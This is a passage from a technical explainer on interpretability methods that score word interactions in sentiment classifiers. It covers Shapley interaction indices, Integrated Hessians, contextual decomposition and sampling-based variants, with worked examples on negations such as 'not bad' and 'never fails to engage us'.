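\Delta_{ij}(S) = f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)
$$

It measures how much more the two words do together than separately, given the visible context. The context can change the answer considerably. Consider an invented model that correctly reads "never fails to engage us" as positive. Leaving out the small words, its logits for "positive" might be:

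| Visible words | Logit |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "never" | −0.4 |
| "fails" | −2.0 |
| "engage" | 1.0 |
| "never", "fails" | −1.4 |
| "never", "engage" | −1.0 |
| "fails", "engage" | −2.2 |
| all three | 2.0 |

With "engage" masked, the score of the pair "never" and "fails" is −1.4 + 0.4 + 2.0 − 0 = 1.0. This is too small to outweigh the words' own negative scores, so the model might seem to handle the double negative badly. With "engage" visible, the pair's score is 2.0 + 1.0 + 2.2 + 1.0 = 6.2. The model reverses "fails" properly only when the sentence includes the verb that follows it.

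The Shapley interaction index averages the second difference over all contexts:

$$
\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)
$$

The weights add up to 1 and give every size of context the same total weight. In the example, each of the two contexts counts for half, so the index is 3.6. For a two-word input, the only context is the empty one, so the index equals the interaction. Some papers scale the index differently. The formula in *MultiSHAP* (2025) has an extra factor of ½, so its scores are half as large.

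An exact calculation needs the model's output for all $2^n$ combinations of visible and masked words in an $n$-word text. The six words of "it never fails to engage us" have only 64 combinations. A 16-word sentence, about the average length of the SST sentences used by Tsang and colleagues, has 65,536, and a 160-word Yelp review has about $10^{48}$. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) ran every combination only for inputs of up to 25 parts, or about 34 million combinations.

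Computing the second difference once per pair, with the rest of the sentence visible, takes much less computation than averaging over contexts. A 16-word sentence needs 137 runs: one for the full sentence, 16 with one word masked and 120 with two masked. These scores describe each pair's effect in the actual sentence, which is usually what matters for explaining an error. Averaging over contexts is more useful for checking whether the model combines two words the same way when the surrounding words change.

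Pair scores still miss interactions that need three or more words. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (Katar, 2026) scored every combination of words in 24 twelve-word sentiment sentences, using six language models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. Interactions among three or more words accounted for 14% to 27% of the output variance, depending on the model. Sentences with negation tended to have more interaction between their first and second halves, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the six models, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. With only 24 sentences, this is weak evidence either way about how much negation adds.

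### Integrated Hessians

Masking treats the model as a closed box. If one has access to the network's derivatives, one can instead measure how it responds as the words fade in gradually. Integrated gradients, a method for scoring single inputs, chooses a baseline $x'$, such as a sentence of zero vectors, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input $x$. It collects the slopes along the way:

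$$
\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha
$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, noticed that $\phi_i$ is itself a function of the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to it again. The result measures how much input $j$ contributed to the score of input $i$. They call the method Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. For two different inputs the formula is

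$$
\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta
$$

The second derivative measures how the slope for one input changes as the other input changes. In a text classifier, the inputs are the individual numbers in the word vectors, so the score for two words is the sum over all pairs that take one number from each word's vector.

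The scores have a property called completeness:

$$
\sum_i \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(x')
$$

The sum includes a term $\Gamma_{ii}$ for each input, which is the input's integrated-gradients score minus its interactions with all the other inputs. All the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the sentence and its output for the baseline, so the size of each score is its contribution to that difference.

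Completeness doesn't guarantee that the output is divided among the scores as one would expect. For example, the function $f = x_1 x_2$ is 0 unless both inputs are present. With both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the second difference under masking is 1, so masking assigns the whole output to the interaction. The double integral in Integrated Hessians gives $\Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21} = 1/4$ and assigns the other half of the output to the single inputs, 1/4 each. Scores from Integrated Hessians are therefore not on the same scale as masking scores, and their single-word terms include part of even a pure interaction.

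Janizek and colleagues illustrate the need for pair scores with XOR, a function that is high when exactly one of two inputs is on and low when both are off or both are on. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the two low cases identical scores, although nothing is present in one and two effects cancel out in the other. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction when both inputs are on. Shapley values also fail to separate the two cases. When both inputs are on, each raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so both values average to 0.

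In "never fails to engage us", either "never" or "fails" alone would make the phrase negative, but together they leave it positive. In a model that captures this interaction, the scores of the two words can therefore be close to zero even though the prediction depends on both.

There is a technical obstacle for networks that use the rectifier, or ReLU. Such networks consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, so their second derivatives are 0 wherever they exist. For example, the earlier CNN filter that supplied model A's whole interaction of 3.5 does so because the sum of its inputs crosses the kink only when both "not" and "bad" are present. The formula for Integrated Hessians would give this pair a score of 0. Janizek and colleagues solve the problem by replacing the rectifier with a smooth curve, SoftPlus, when they compute the explanation:

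$$
\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)
$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the curve is to the rectifier. The network needs no retraining, and with a smaller $\beta$, an accurate integral needs fewer points along the path. Fewer than 300 points were generally enough, and often about 50 were. But the scores then describe a slightly different network, so it's sensible to check that the smoothed version makes the same error. Max pooling also creates kinks where the maximum switches from one window to another, and SoftPlus doesn't remove those. If the scores don't add up to the change in the logit, the method may have missed an interaction at one of these kinks.

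Since nobody knows the true interactions inside a sentiment classifier, Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data. In one experiment, the correct answer was a weighted sum of 20 interactions among ten random numbers. They ranked the interactions with each method, replaced the highest-ranked ones with noise, retrained the network and measured how fast its error grew. Integrated Hessians identified the important interactions about as well as an estimate of the Shapley interaction index and better than the other three methods, including a version of contextual decomposition, which splits the output between a phrase and the rest of the input.

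A second experiment used five inputs and compared each method's scores with the true interactions for individual examples. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering:

| Method | Products of two inputs | Larger or smaller of two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Second derivative at the input only | 0.008 | −0.086 |
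| Contextual decomposition | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Both leading methods were nearly perfect on products. On maximums and minimums, they recovered the correct order when their scores were averaged over many examples, but not for individual examples. Explaining a wrong prediction requires scores for a single sentence, so this weakness matters, especially for CNNs, which take maximums when pooling.

In practice, the Shapley interaction index and Integrated Hessians differ mainly in speed. Estimating the Shapley interaction index for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each would have taken about 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives on small inputs but scaled much better.

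### "This movie was not bad"

Janizek and colleagues applied their method to two classifiers that they had trained on SST and that gave opposite predictions for the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of the pretrained network BERT, was 90.7% accurate on the validation sentences and classified this sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence (a logit of about 4.0 in favour of "positive"). A small CNN that they trained from scratch was 82% accurate and classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence (a logit of about 3.7 in favour of "negative").

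The two models differ in their pair scores. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" itself was negative. In the CNN, most interactions were negative, including those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". The researchers conclude that the CNN did not fully capture the positive interaction between negators and negative adjectives.

The CNN lacks a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" that is strong enough to outweigh the other scores, so the fault is a missing interaction, as in model B. The negative score for "movie" and "bad" is probably not the fault. DistilBERT gave similar scores to "movie" and the negative adjectives describing it in other sentences, which makes sense because "bad movie" is a complaint.

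The CNN's design didn't prevent it from learning this, since its filters were three and eight words wide and could cover "not bad" in a single window. But we can't tell from the comparison what the CNN would have needed, because DistilBERT had a different design, many more parameters and far more training text.

Negative words can also have positive interactions because of saturation, where each added word has less effect than it would alone. Janizek and colleagues gave DistilBERT a series of phrases from "a bad movie" to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Its confidence in "negative" rose only from 99.81% to 99.84%, or from about 6.3 to 6.4 in logits. The first adjective had already produced nearly all of this confidence, so each further one added much less than it would have alone. The adjectives therefore had positive interactions with each other, even though none of them reversed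 another.

A positive pair score is therefore not enough to show that a model handles a negation correctly. For "not bad", the logit for "positive" should also be higher with "not" than without it. In model A, adding "not" raises this logit from −2.0 to +1.0. Under saturation, the second negative word would still lower the logit, but by less than expected.

Tsang and colleagues examined whether the interaction between two words kept the same sign in different sentences, using SST test sentences and IMDB reviews. Their LSTM consistently gave a positive interaction to the pairs "too"/"bad" and "only"/"worse", which they consider a mistake by the model. The same check helps explain this finding. If "too bad" scores higher than "bad", the interaction has the wrong sign and "too" is acting as a negator. If it scores lower, but by less than "too" would lower the score on its own, the cause may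 be saturation.

To test whether such a pattern was a coincidence, they retrained the LSTM to reverse the interaction in the neighbourhood of a single sentence. The interaction's sign then changed in almost all other sentences containing that pair, while test accuracy fell by 1.5% on average. The model had apparently learned a general rule about the two words. An error caused by such a rule is likely to recur wherever the pair appears.

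Word scores can also be misleading for intensifiers. In DistilBERT, "painfully" had a negative score but a large positive interaction with "funny" in "painfully funny". The model had learned that "painfully" strengthens "funny", but the word scores alone would suggest that it wrongly treated "painfully" as criticism.

### How the filler changes the scores

All of these scores depend on what replaces a missing word. Arras and colleagues use a vector of zeros. Janizek and colleagues also use zeros for text, noting that this vector normally represents the padding token, which fills up short sentences. Kang and colleagues use the mask token used to pretrain models like BERT. Another option is to delete the words.

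No filler is completely neutral. Suppose that model A's training data sometimes contained a negator followed by padding, mostly in short complaints such as "no" or "never". The model might then score "not" followed by filler at −1.5 instead of −0.5. Its score for "not bad" is still 1.0, but the interaction rises from 3.5 to 1.0 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 4.5. The Shapley value of "not" falls from 1.25 to 0.75, and that of "bad" rises from −0.25 to +0.25, so "bad" now counts as evidence for "positive" instead of against it only because the filler is different.

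Deleting words avoids strange tokens but moves the remaining words closer together. Deleting "fails to" from "never fails to engage us" leaves "never engage us", a natural phrase with its own meaning. In a CNN, deletion also creates windows that weren't in the original sentence. Replacing words with zeros keeps the other words in place but can produce sentences unlike anything in the training data, and the output for such a sentence may be poor evidence about the original.

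Gradient-based methods have the same problem. Gradient times input implicitly compares each word with zero. Integrated Hessians needs an explicit baseline, and most points on the path from that baseline to the sentence don't correspond to actual words. Janizek and colleagues suggest averaging over several baselines from the training data when there is no natural single choice. The average then depends on which examples are drawn, but less on the peculiarities of any one example.

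The choice of filler doesn't always matter much. In one experiment, Arras and colleagues removed up to three words per sentence and got similar results whether they deleted the words or set their vectors to zero. But those results were averaged over many sentences, and the score of a particular pair can still change. To explain a single error, it's therefore worth computing the important scores with at least two fillers and relying only on signs that stay the same.

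### Longer reviews

A sentence of up to about 15 words can be scored exactly, because a small network can process all the masked versions quickly. A 160-word review has 12,720 pairs of words and far too many contexts to try. Methods from 2025 and 2026 handle such texts by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, uses a Fourier transform to represent the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of words. The size of a set's term is the average of the model's outputs over all $2^n$ ways of masking the sentence, with the sign of an output reversed when an odd number of the set's words are masked. For a pair of words, this equals the average second difference over all contexts, divided by 4. In model A it is 3.5/4 = 0.875. SPEX assumes that nearly all the terms are close to zero. It uses masking patterns based on an error-correcting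 code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy signals, to find the large terms without checking each one.

SPEX can handle about 1,000 words, while earlier interaction methods stopped at around 20. Kang and colleagues tested it on IMDB reviews and SST sentences with DistilBERT, and on two question-answering datasets with a larger language model. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the models' outputs for masked text up to 20% better than methods based on single words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it identified "never fails" as a double negative. It can fail when the output depends on many small interactions, and it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 words.

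*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this number about tenfold. It builds on the observation that when a large group of words interacts strongly, the smaller groups within it usually do too. For the strongest interactions in a sample of reviews, more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one word were also among the strongest. ProxySPEX therefore masks random words, records the model's outputs and trains a set of decision trees to predict them. It then extracts the interactions from the trees. On IMDB reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms were enough to describe the trees' predictions well.

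ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, also trains decision trees on masked inputs but computes the Shapley interaction index from them exactly. Because the trees only approximate the model, it can add a correction estimated from the differences between their outputs and the model's. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. The correction generally helped when an input had fewer than 30 features. With more features, it could make the scores worse unless the model was run a very large number of times. The correction is therefore suitable for a typical SST sentence but probably not for a Yelp review.

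*shapiq* (2024) describes an open software package with seven algorithms for estimating interactions, so users don't have to implement the calculations themselves. The package can also compute interactions exactly for small inputs, and it includes exact results for 2,042 test configurations for checking estimates.

The methods based on decision trees can be inefficient at finding double negatives. Trees grow by choosing one word at a time, whichever best separates high outputs from low ones. If "never" and "fails" cancel out as in XOR, neither word separates the outputs well on its own, so the trees may need many more masked examples to find the pair. When the suspected error is a double negative in a long review, computing the second difference for those two words directly takes only four model runs.

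## Scoring whole phrases

In "it never fails to engage us", the negator "never" applies to the whole phrase "fails to engage us". That phrase has its own sentiment, which "never" should reverse, so it would help to score the phrase both with and without "never". Adding up word scores doesn't give these phrase scores, because the sum handles interactions between words badly or leaves them out. Masking can score a phrase, but it feeds the network unnatural sentences.

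Contextual decomposition (CD), which Murdoch and colleagues introduced in 2018, runs the network on the whole sentence and splits each internal value into a part due to the phrase being scored and a remainder.

### Splitting the state of an LSTM

At every step, CD writes the LSTM's memory and its state as sums of two parts:

$$
c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t
$$

The $\beta$ parts come from the phrase alone. The $\gamma$ parts contain everything that involves at least one other word, and they also collect what the network would compute without any words. All the parts start at 0. After the last word, the logits split in the same way:

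$$
z = W h_T = W\beta_T + W\gamma_T
$$

The phrase score is the target class's entry in $W\beta_T$. This score and the remainder sum exactly to the logit. Murdoch and colleagues worked with two classes and used the difference between their scores, which corresponds to taking the logit difference as the target.

An LSTM doesn't only add, so CD needs a rule for squashing functions and another for products. The input gate, for example, applies $\sigma$ to a sum of four terms: the current word, the phrase's part of the previous state, the remainder of that state and the bias. CD turns the gate into a sum of four shares, a step called linearization. A term's share is its Shapley value: the average change in the function's value when that term arrives, over all the possible orders. With only two terms inside a tanh, the share of $y_1$ is

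$$
L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]\Big)
$$

For example, tanh(1 − 2) is −0.762. Adding the 1 first raises the value from 0 to 0.762, while adding it second raises the value from −0.964 to −0.762, a change of 0.202. Its share is the average of the two changes, 0.482. The −2 changes the value by −0.964 if added first and by −1.523 if added second, so its share is −1.244. The two shares add up to the full value, −0.762. With at most four terms there are at most 24 orders, so the calculation takes little compute.

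The gates then multiply other values. Write $i^p$ for the phrase's share of the input gate, $i^r$ for the share of the other words and $i^b$ for the share of the bias, and likewise for the candidate $g$ and the forget gate $f$. The current word belongs to $p$ if it is in the phrase and to $r$ if it isn't. Expanding $i_t \odot g_t$ gives nine products, of which CD assigns three to the phrase:

$$
\beta^u_t = i^p \odot g^p + i^p \odot g^b + i^b \odot g^p
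$$

Every product that involves another word goes to the remainder. So does $i^b \odot g^b$, which involves no word at all. From the old memory, the phrase keeps what its own share of the forget gate and the bias let through:

$$
\beta^f_t = (f^p + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1}, \qquad \beta^c_t = \beta^f_t + \beta^u_t, \qquad \beta_t = o_t \odot L(\beta^c_t)
$$

Murdoch and colleagues left the output gate $o_t$ whole because splitting it didn't improve their results.

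An invented example shows what the products capture. Suppose that an LSTM has read "not" and has now reached "good", and that one entry of its memory counts towards "positive". The shares for this entry are:

| | "not" | "good" | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Candidate | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The network adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to this entry. If the phrase is "good", its part is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.49. The same rule gives −0.07 for "not". For "not good", the shares are −0.2 and 0.6, and the phrase's part is 0.16, which is 0.26 less than the sum of the two words' parts. Nearly all of this gap is the product −0.3 × 0.8 = −0.24, the effect of "not" closing the gate on "good".

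### The interaction score

If $\phi$ is the CD score and $ab$ is the phrase made of $a$ followed by $b$, the interaction is

$$
I_{\mathrm{CD}}(a,b) = \phi(ab) - \phi(a) - \phi(b)
$$

The masking formula's fourth term, for the empty input, drops out here because the empty phrase always scores 0. Either part can be several words long. For example, $a$ can be "never" and $b$ "fails to engage us". If the model misreads the sentence and this interaction is close to 0, the model is missing the interaction. If the interaction is large and positive but the rest of the sentence outweighs it, the error has another cause. Scoring a phrase takes about as much computation as running the network once, and a 16-word sentence has only 136 phrases, so it is practical to score them all.

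The scores depend on which products belong to the phrase, which is partly a matter of choice. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, adapted CD to study how an LSTM predicts the next word. They credited the phrase with its own signal even when other words control the gate it passes through. In the example above, this adds the −0.24 to the score of "good", lowering it from 0.49 to 0.25. They argue that the original rule loses relevant information. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when the network has to predict that form. The original rule seems more useful for negation, since it leaves "good" clearly positive and puts the effect of "not" into the interaction.

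How to treat the bias is another such choice. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they used only the orders in which the bias comes first. Jumelet and colleagues object that this gives the bias too large a share. For example, if one of the terms in tanh(1 + 1) is a bias, always putting it first gives it 0.762 and the other term 0.202, while averaging over both orders gives each 0.482. In Jumelet and colleagues' study, using all the orders changed the exact numbers but not the conclusions. Two programs that implement CD can still score the same phrase differently, so scores are only comparable if they come from the same version.

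### Evidence from SST and Yelp

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on two LSTMs, one trained on two-class SST and the other on Yelp. They compared it with gradient times input, masking, integrated gradients and cell decomposition, an earlier method that splits the LSTM's memory into one term per word. Masking can score a phrase directly, but for the other three methods they added up the scores of the phrase's words.

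| Method | Word scores, SST | Word scores, Yelp | Opposing phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Masking | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

The first two columns give the correlation between each method's word scores and the coefficients of a logistic regression trained on the same data. CD had the highest correlation on SST and the second highest on Yelp, after cell decomposition. A high correlation shows that the word scores are sensible, but the coefficients come from a different model, so a faithful score should disagree with them where the LSTM has learned something odd about a word.

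The last column shows how well each method scores phrases. The researchers looked for SST reviews in which a phrase between a third and two thirds of the review's length has the opposite label to the whole. In one, the reviewer finds it "easy to love Robin Tunney", but "it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". A good method should still give the positive phrases higher scores than the negative ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic measures how well the two groups separate. It is 0 if the positive phrases don't score higher at all and 1 if the groups don't overlap. CD reached 0.74. Cell decomposition ranked the groups the wrong way round, and integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

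This is better evidence than the correlations because the labels come from people, not from another model, but the margin over gradient times input (0.61) is not huge. Gradient times input also had the lowest correlations of all for single words, so a method's results on words are evidently a poor guide to its results on phrases.

A similar test on Yelp used phrases of up to five words. One example is "used to be my favorite", which is a complaint even though "favorite" is strongly positive (its logistic regression coefficient is in the 93rd percentile). CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or very negative. Across many such phrases, the other methods' scores for positive and negative subphrases had nearly identical distributions, while CD's distributions were clearly separate.

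Murdoch and colleagues treat this as a failure of the other methods, but masking measures something different from CD. The word "favorite" can count against a restaurant in "used to be my favorite", just as "bad" had a positive masking score in model A. CD is better for finding what "favorite" contributes before "used to be" reverses it, which is usually what one needs to know to locate an error.

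For negation, the researchers searched the SST training data for phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negator followed by something positive or negative, and computed the interaction between the negator and the rest of the phrase. The interactions were mostly positive for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and mostly negative for phrases such as "isn't very interesting", with a clear gap between the two groups. Both groups were at the extremes of the distribution of interactions for short phrases in general. Masking also partly separated the groups, but many of its scores overlapped around zero.

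The network had therefore learned that negators can make positive phrases negative and negative phrases positive. The LSTM of Arras and colleagues, by contrast, treated nearly every negated negative word as negative. CD also produces a vector for each phrase and interaction, and in Murdoch and colleagues' network the nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails". So the error on "it never fails to engage us" isn't inevitable for an LSTM trained on SST. But Murdoch and colleagues don't report how often the positive interactions were strong enough to make the prediction correct.

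### Convolutional networks

Two groups extended CD to CNNs at about the same time. In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) studied networks that predict grammatical features of a word, such as number, from its letters. In *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) aimed for a version for images as well as text.

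Both versions apply a filter's weights $W$ separately to the phrase part and the remainder, which is exact because a weighted sum is linear. For max pooling, both find the window with the highest total value, as the network does, and pass on that window's $\beta$ and $\gamma$. A phrase with no words in that window gets nothing from that filter, even if its own window's total was only slightly lower.

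The two groups differ over the bias and the rectifier. Godin and colleagues assign the bias to the remainder and divide the rectifier's output by averaging over orders, as for the tanh above. Singh and colleagues started with nearly the same rules, but these worked badly on deep image networks. They therefore divided the bias in proportion to the sizes of the two parts:

$$
\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b, \qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b
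$$

They then applied the rectifier to the phrase part alone and left the rest of the output to the remainder:

$$
\beta'' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta'), \qquad \gamma'' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta' + \gamma') - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta')
$$

According to Singh and colleagues, these changes reduced noise and prevented unrealistically large scores on images but made little difference to their smaller models. Their SST model was an LSTM, which has no convolutions or rectifiers, so this is weak evidence about text CNNs.

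Godin and colleagues tested their version of CD on a case with a known answer. They added an artificial character to Spanish words and varied how closely it matched whether the word was singular or plural. When the character marked every singular word and no plural one, CD gave it the highest score in all the singular test words. When it was equally common in both classes, CD attributed the prediction to the other characters. This supports CD's scores for single inputs, but the test didn't involve interactions.

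Working through small filters suggests that interactions are less secure. The filter that supplied model A's interaction (1 for "not", 1 for a following "bad", a bias of −1.5 and a rectifier) has an interaction of 0.5 under masking. Under the rules of Singh and colleagues, "not" gets 1 plus half the bias, or 0.25, and so does "bad". "Not bad" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the interaction is 0. Compare a second invented filter, which adds 1.5 for "good", subtracts 1 for a preceding "not" and has no bias:

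| Filter | Masking | Singh and colleagues | Godin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to "not bad" | 0.5 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Responds to "good", less after "not" | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

In a CNN, a CD interaction near 0 therefore doesn't show that the network failed to combine the words. The network may have combined them in a way whose effect the rules divide between the words, so the masking interaction is worth computing as well.

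### Why the scores still depend on context

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, identified the general problem behind such cases. They define an interaction as the score of a combined phrase minus the scores that its parts have on their own. The definition works only if each part's score is independent of the other part. If one replaces the words around a phrase, the phrase's score should stay the same:

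$$
\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x})
$$

Here $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are two sentences that both contain the phrase $p$. CD is supposed to isolate the phrase's own contribution, but it doesn't satisfy this condition. When it linearizes a function $\sigma$ with a bias $\zeta$, the phrase's share is

$$
\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\beta + \gamma + \zeta) - \sigma(\gamma + \zeta)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\beta + \zeta) - \sigma(\zeta)\big]
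$$

and $\gamma$, which comes from the other words, appears in the first half. In the tanh example, the 1 has a share of 0.482 next to −2, but it would have 0.396 next to +2 and 0.762 by itself. The rules of Singh and colleagues remove $\gamma$ from the activation function, but it comes back in through the division of the bias. In an LSTM there is another route that Jin and colleagues don't discuss, because the unsplit output gate depends on every word read so far.

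This matters most for the interaction score. If the 1 and the −2 come from two words that make up the whole input, the combined phrase scores −0.762 and the parts score 0.482 and −1.244, so the interaction is 0. If we instead use the values that each part has by itself, 0.762 and −0.964, the interaction is −0.560. CD divides this effect between the two parts, much as Shapley values do, so subtracting their scores from the phrase's score removes it. The problem doesn't affect the products in an LSTM, which may be why Murdoch and colleagues could still separate the two kinds of negation. It may also help explain why CD's interaction scores were almost unrelated to the true ones in the simulations of Janizek and colleagues. Arras and colleagues later found that CD also fails on a toy subtraction task.

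### Averaging over sampled contexts

To make the scores less dependent on one sentence, Jin and colleagues average over many possible surroundings. They replace up to $N$ words around the phrase with words sampled from a language model, a program that predicts likely words, which they trained on the same reviews. In each new sentence, they measure how much the phrase changes the output:

$$
\phi(p, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\big[\, s(x_{-\delta}; \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta) \,\big]
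$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for the class, $x_{-\delta}$ is the sentence without the replaced words, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is the sampled words, and $\setminus p$ means the phrase is missing. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", one would sample different words before and after it and average the effect of removing "very".

Sampling and occlusion (SOC) applies this formula directly, replacing the phrase with padding. It works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. With the researchers' 20 samples per phrase, it takes 40 model runs per phrase, or 5,440 for all the phrases in a 16-word sentence.

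Sampling contextual decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea inside the network. It records the input $h$ of every non-linear function for each sampled context and replaces CD's linearization with an average:

$$
\beta' = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\big]
$$

SCD also treats the products in an LSTM this way. It averages the products between the phrase and the surrounding words over the samples and assigns them to the phrase, whereas CD assigns them to the remainder.

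Jin and colleagues compared the methods on an LSTM with 82% accuracy and a BERT model with 92%, neither of which they had trained on SST's phrase labels. For every phrase in SST's parse trees, they computed a score and then its correlation with the human rating:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.565 | 0.663 |
| SCD | 0.566 | 0.602 |
| Gradients with Shapley-style averaging | 0.540 | 0.599 |
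| The phrase fed to the model by itself | 0.559 | 0.489 |
| Masking | 0.490 | 0.408 |
| CD, original rules | 0.473 | 0.307 |
| CD, rules of Singh and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.370 |

SOC does much better than CD on BERT. On the LSTM, both sampling methods, SOC and SCD, also beat CD, but they barely improve on feeding the phrase to the model by itself, which takes a single run. This shortcut can fail because a network may respond to a fragment quite differently from how it uses the same words in a sentence. The researchers trained another LSTM on the normal reviews plus isolated words with reversed labels. It was as accurate as the first on full sentences, but the shortcut's correlation with the ratings fell to 0.09, while those of SOC and SCD stayed above 0.55.

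The language model matters because long phrases rarely occur twice. Averaging over the training sentences that contain a phrase, instead of sampling its surrounding words from the language model, gave correlations of only 0.496 for the LSTM and 0.474 for BERT. Replacing the surrounding words with padding also did much worse than sampling them.

The table does not reliably rank the methods by faithfulness, for two reasons. SST's raters saw each phrase without its sentence, so their ratings favour methods that remove the influence of context. The ratings also reflect what the phrases mean to people rather than to the model. If a model misreads "never fails", a faithful score will differ from the raters' score, which lowers the method's correlation.

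### What averaging loses in a single sentence

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are a kind of global explanation, which describes a model's average behaviour. This can differ from what the model did with one particular sentence, which is what someone explaining an error wants to know.

The invented model from the previous section reads "never fails to engage us" correctly. Masking "fails" lowers its logit for "positive" from 2.0 to −1.0, so the word scores 3.0. Without "never", masking "fails" raises the logit from −2.2 to 1.0, so the word scores −3.2. If 2 of 20 sampled contexts contain a negator like "never", the average score is (2 × 3.0 − 18 × 3.2)/20 = −2.58. If a faulty model gives the full sentence a logit of −1.5 but is otherwise identical, the masking score of "fails" drops from 3.0 to −0.5, a large change that points to the fault, but the average only moves from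 −2.58 to −2.93.

In short sentences, the averaged score of a single word may depend very little on the rest of the sentence. Jin and colleagues set $N$ to 10, which is enough to replace all the words around "fails" in "it never fails to engage us". The score of "fails" would then be roughly the same in any other sentence of that length. Longer phrases are less affected because they leave fewer words to replace. Only "it" can change when scoring "never fails to engage us", and nothing can change when scoring the whole sentence. The researchers therefore argue that averaged scores can still explain individual predictions when the phrases are arranged in a tree.

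The averages help show whether an error is typical. If the averaged interaction between "never" and "fails" is also close to zero, the model probably mishandles the pair in general, and other sentences should show the same error. If it is strongly positive, the model can usually handle the pair, so something in this sentence must have interfered, and the unaveraged score is the one to investigate.

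### Transformers

Attention makes phrases harder to isolate because each layer mixes the vectors of all the words, using weights computed from those same vectors. When Jin and colleagues applied SCD to BERT, they had to leave the softmax, which produces these weights, undivided.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, found a way to divide it. Attention compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from others and uses the results to weight a third set, the "values". Their rule computes the phrase's attention weights using only the phrase parts of the queries and keys, and applies them to the phrase parts of the values:

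$$
\beta_{\text{probs}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{key}}^{\top}\beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \beta_z = \beta_{\text{probs}}\,\beta_{\text{value}}
$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. As in the LSTM, everything not assigned to the phrase part goes to the remainder, so the effect that a negator outside the phrase has on it doesn't count towards the phrase's score. But the weights in the phrase part add up to 1, as softmax weights always do, however little the model attended to the phrase.

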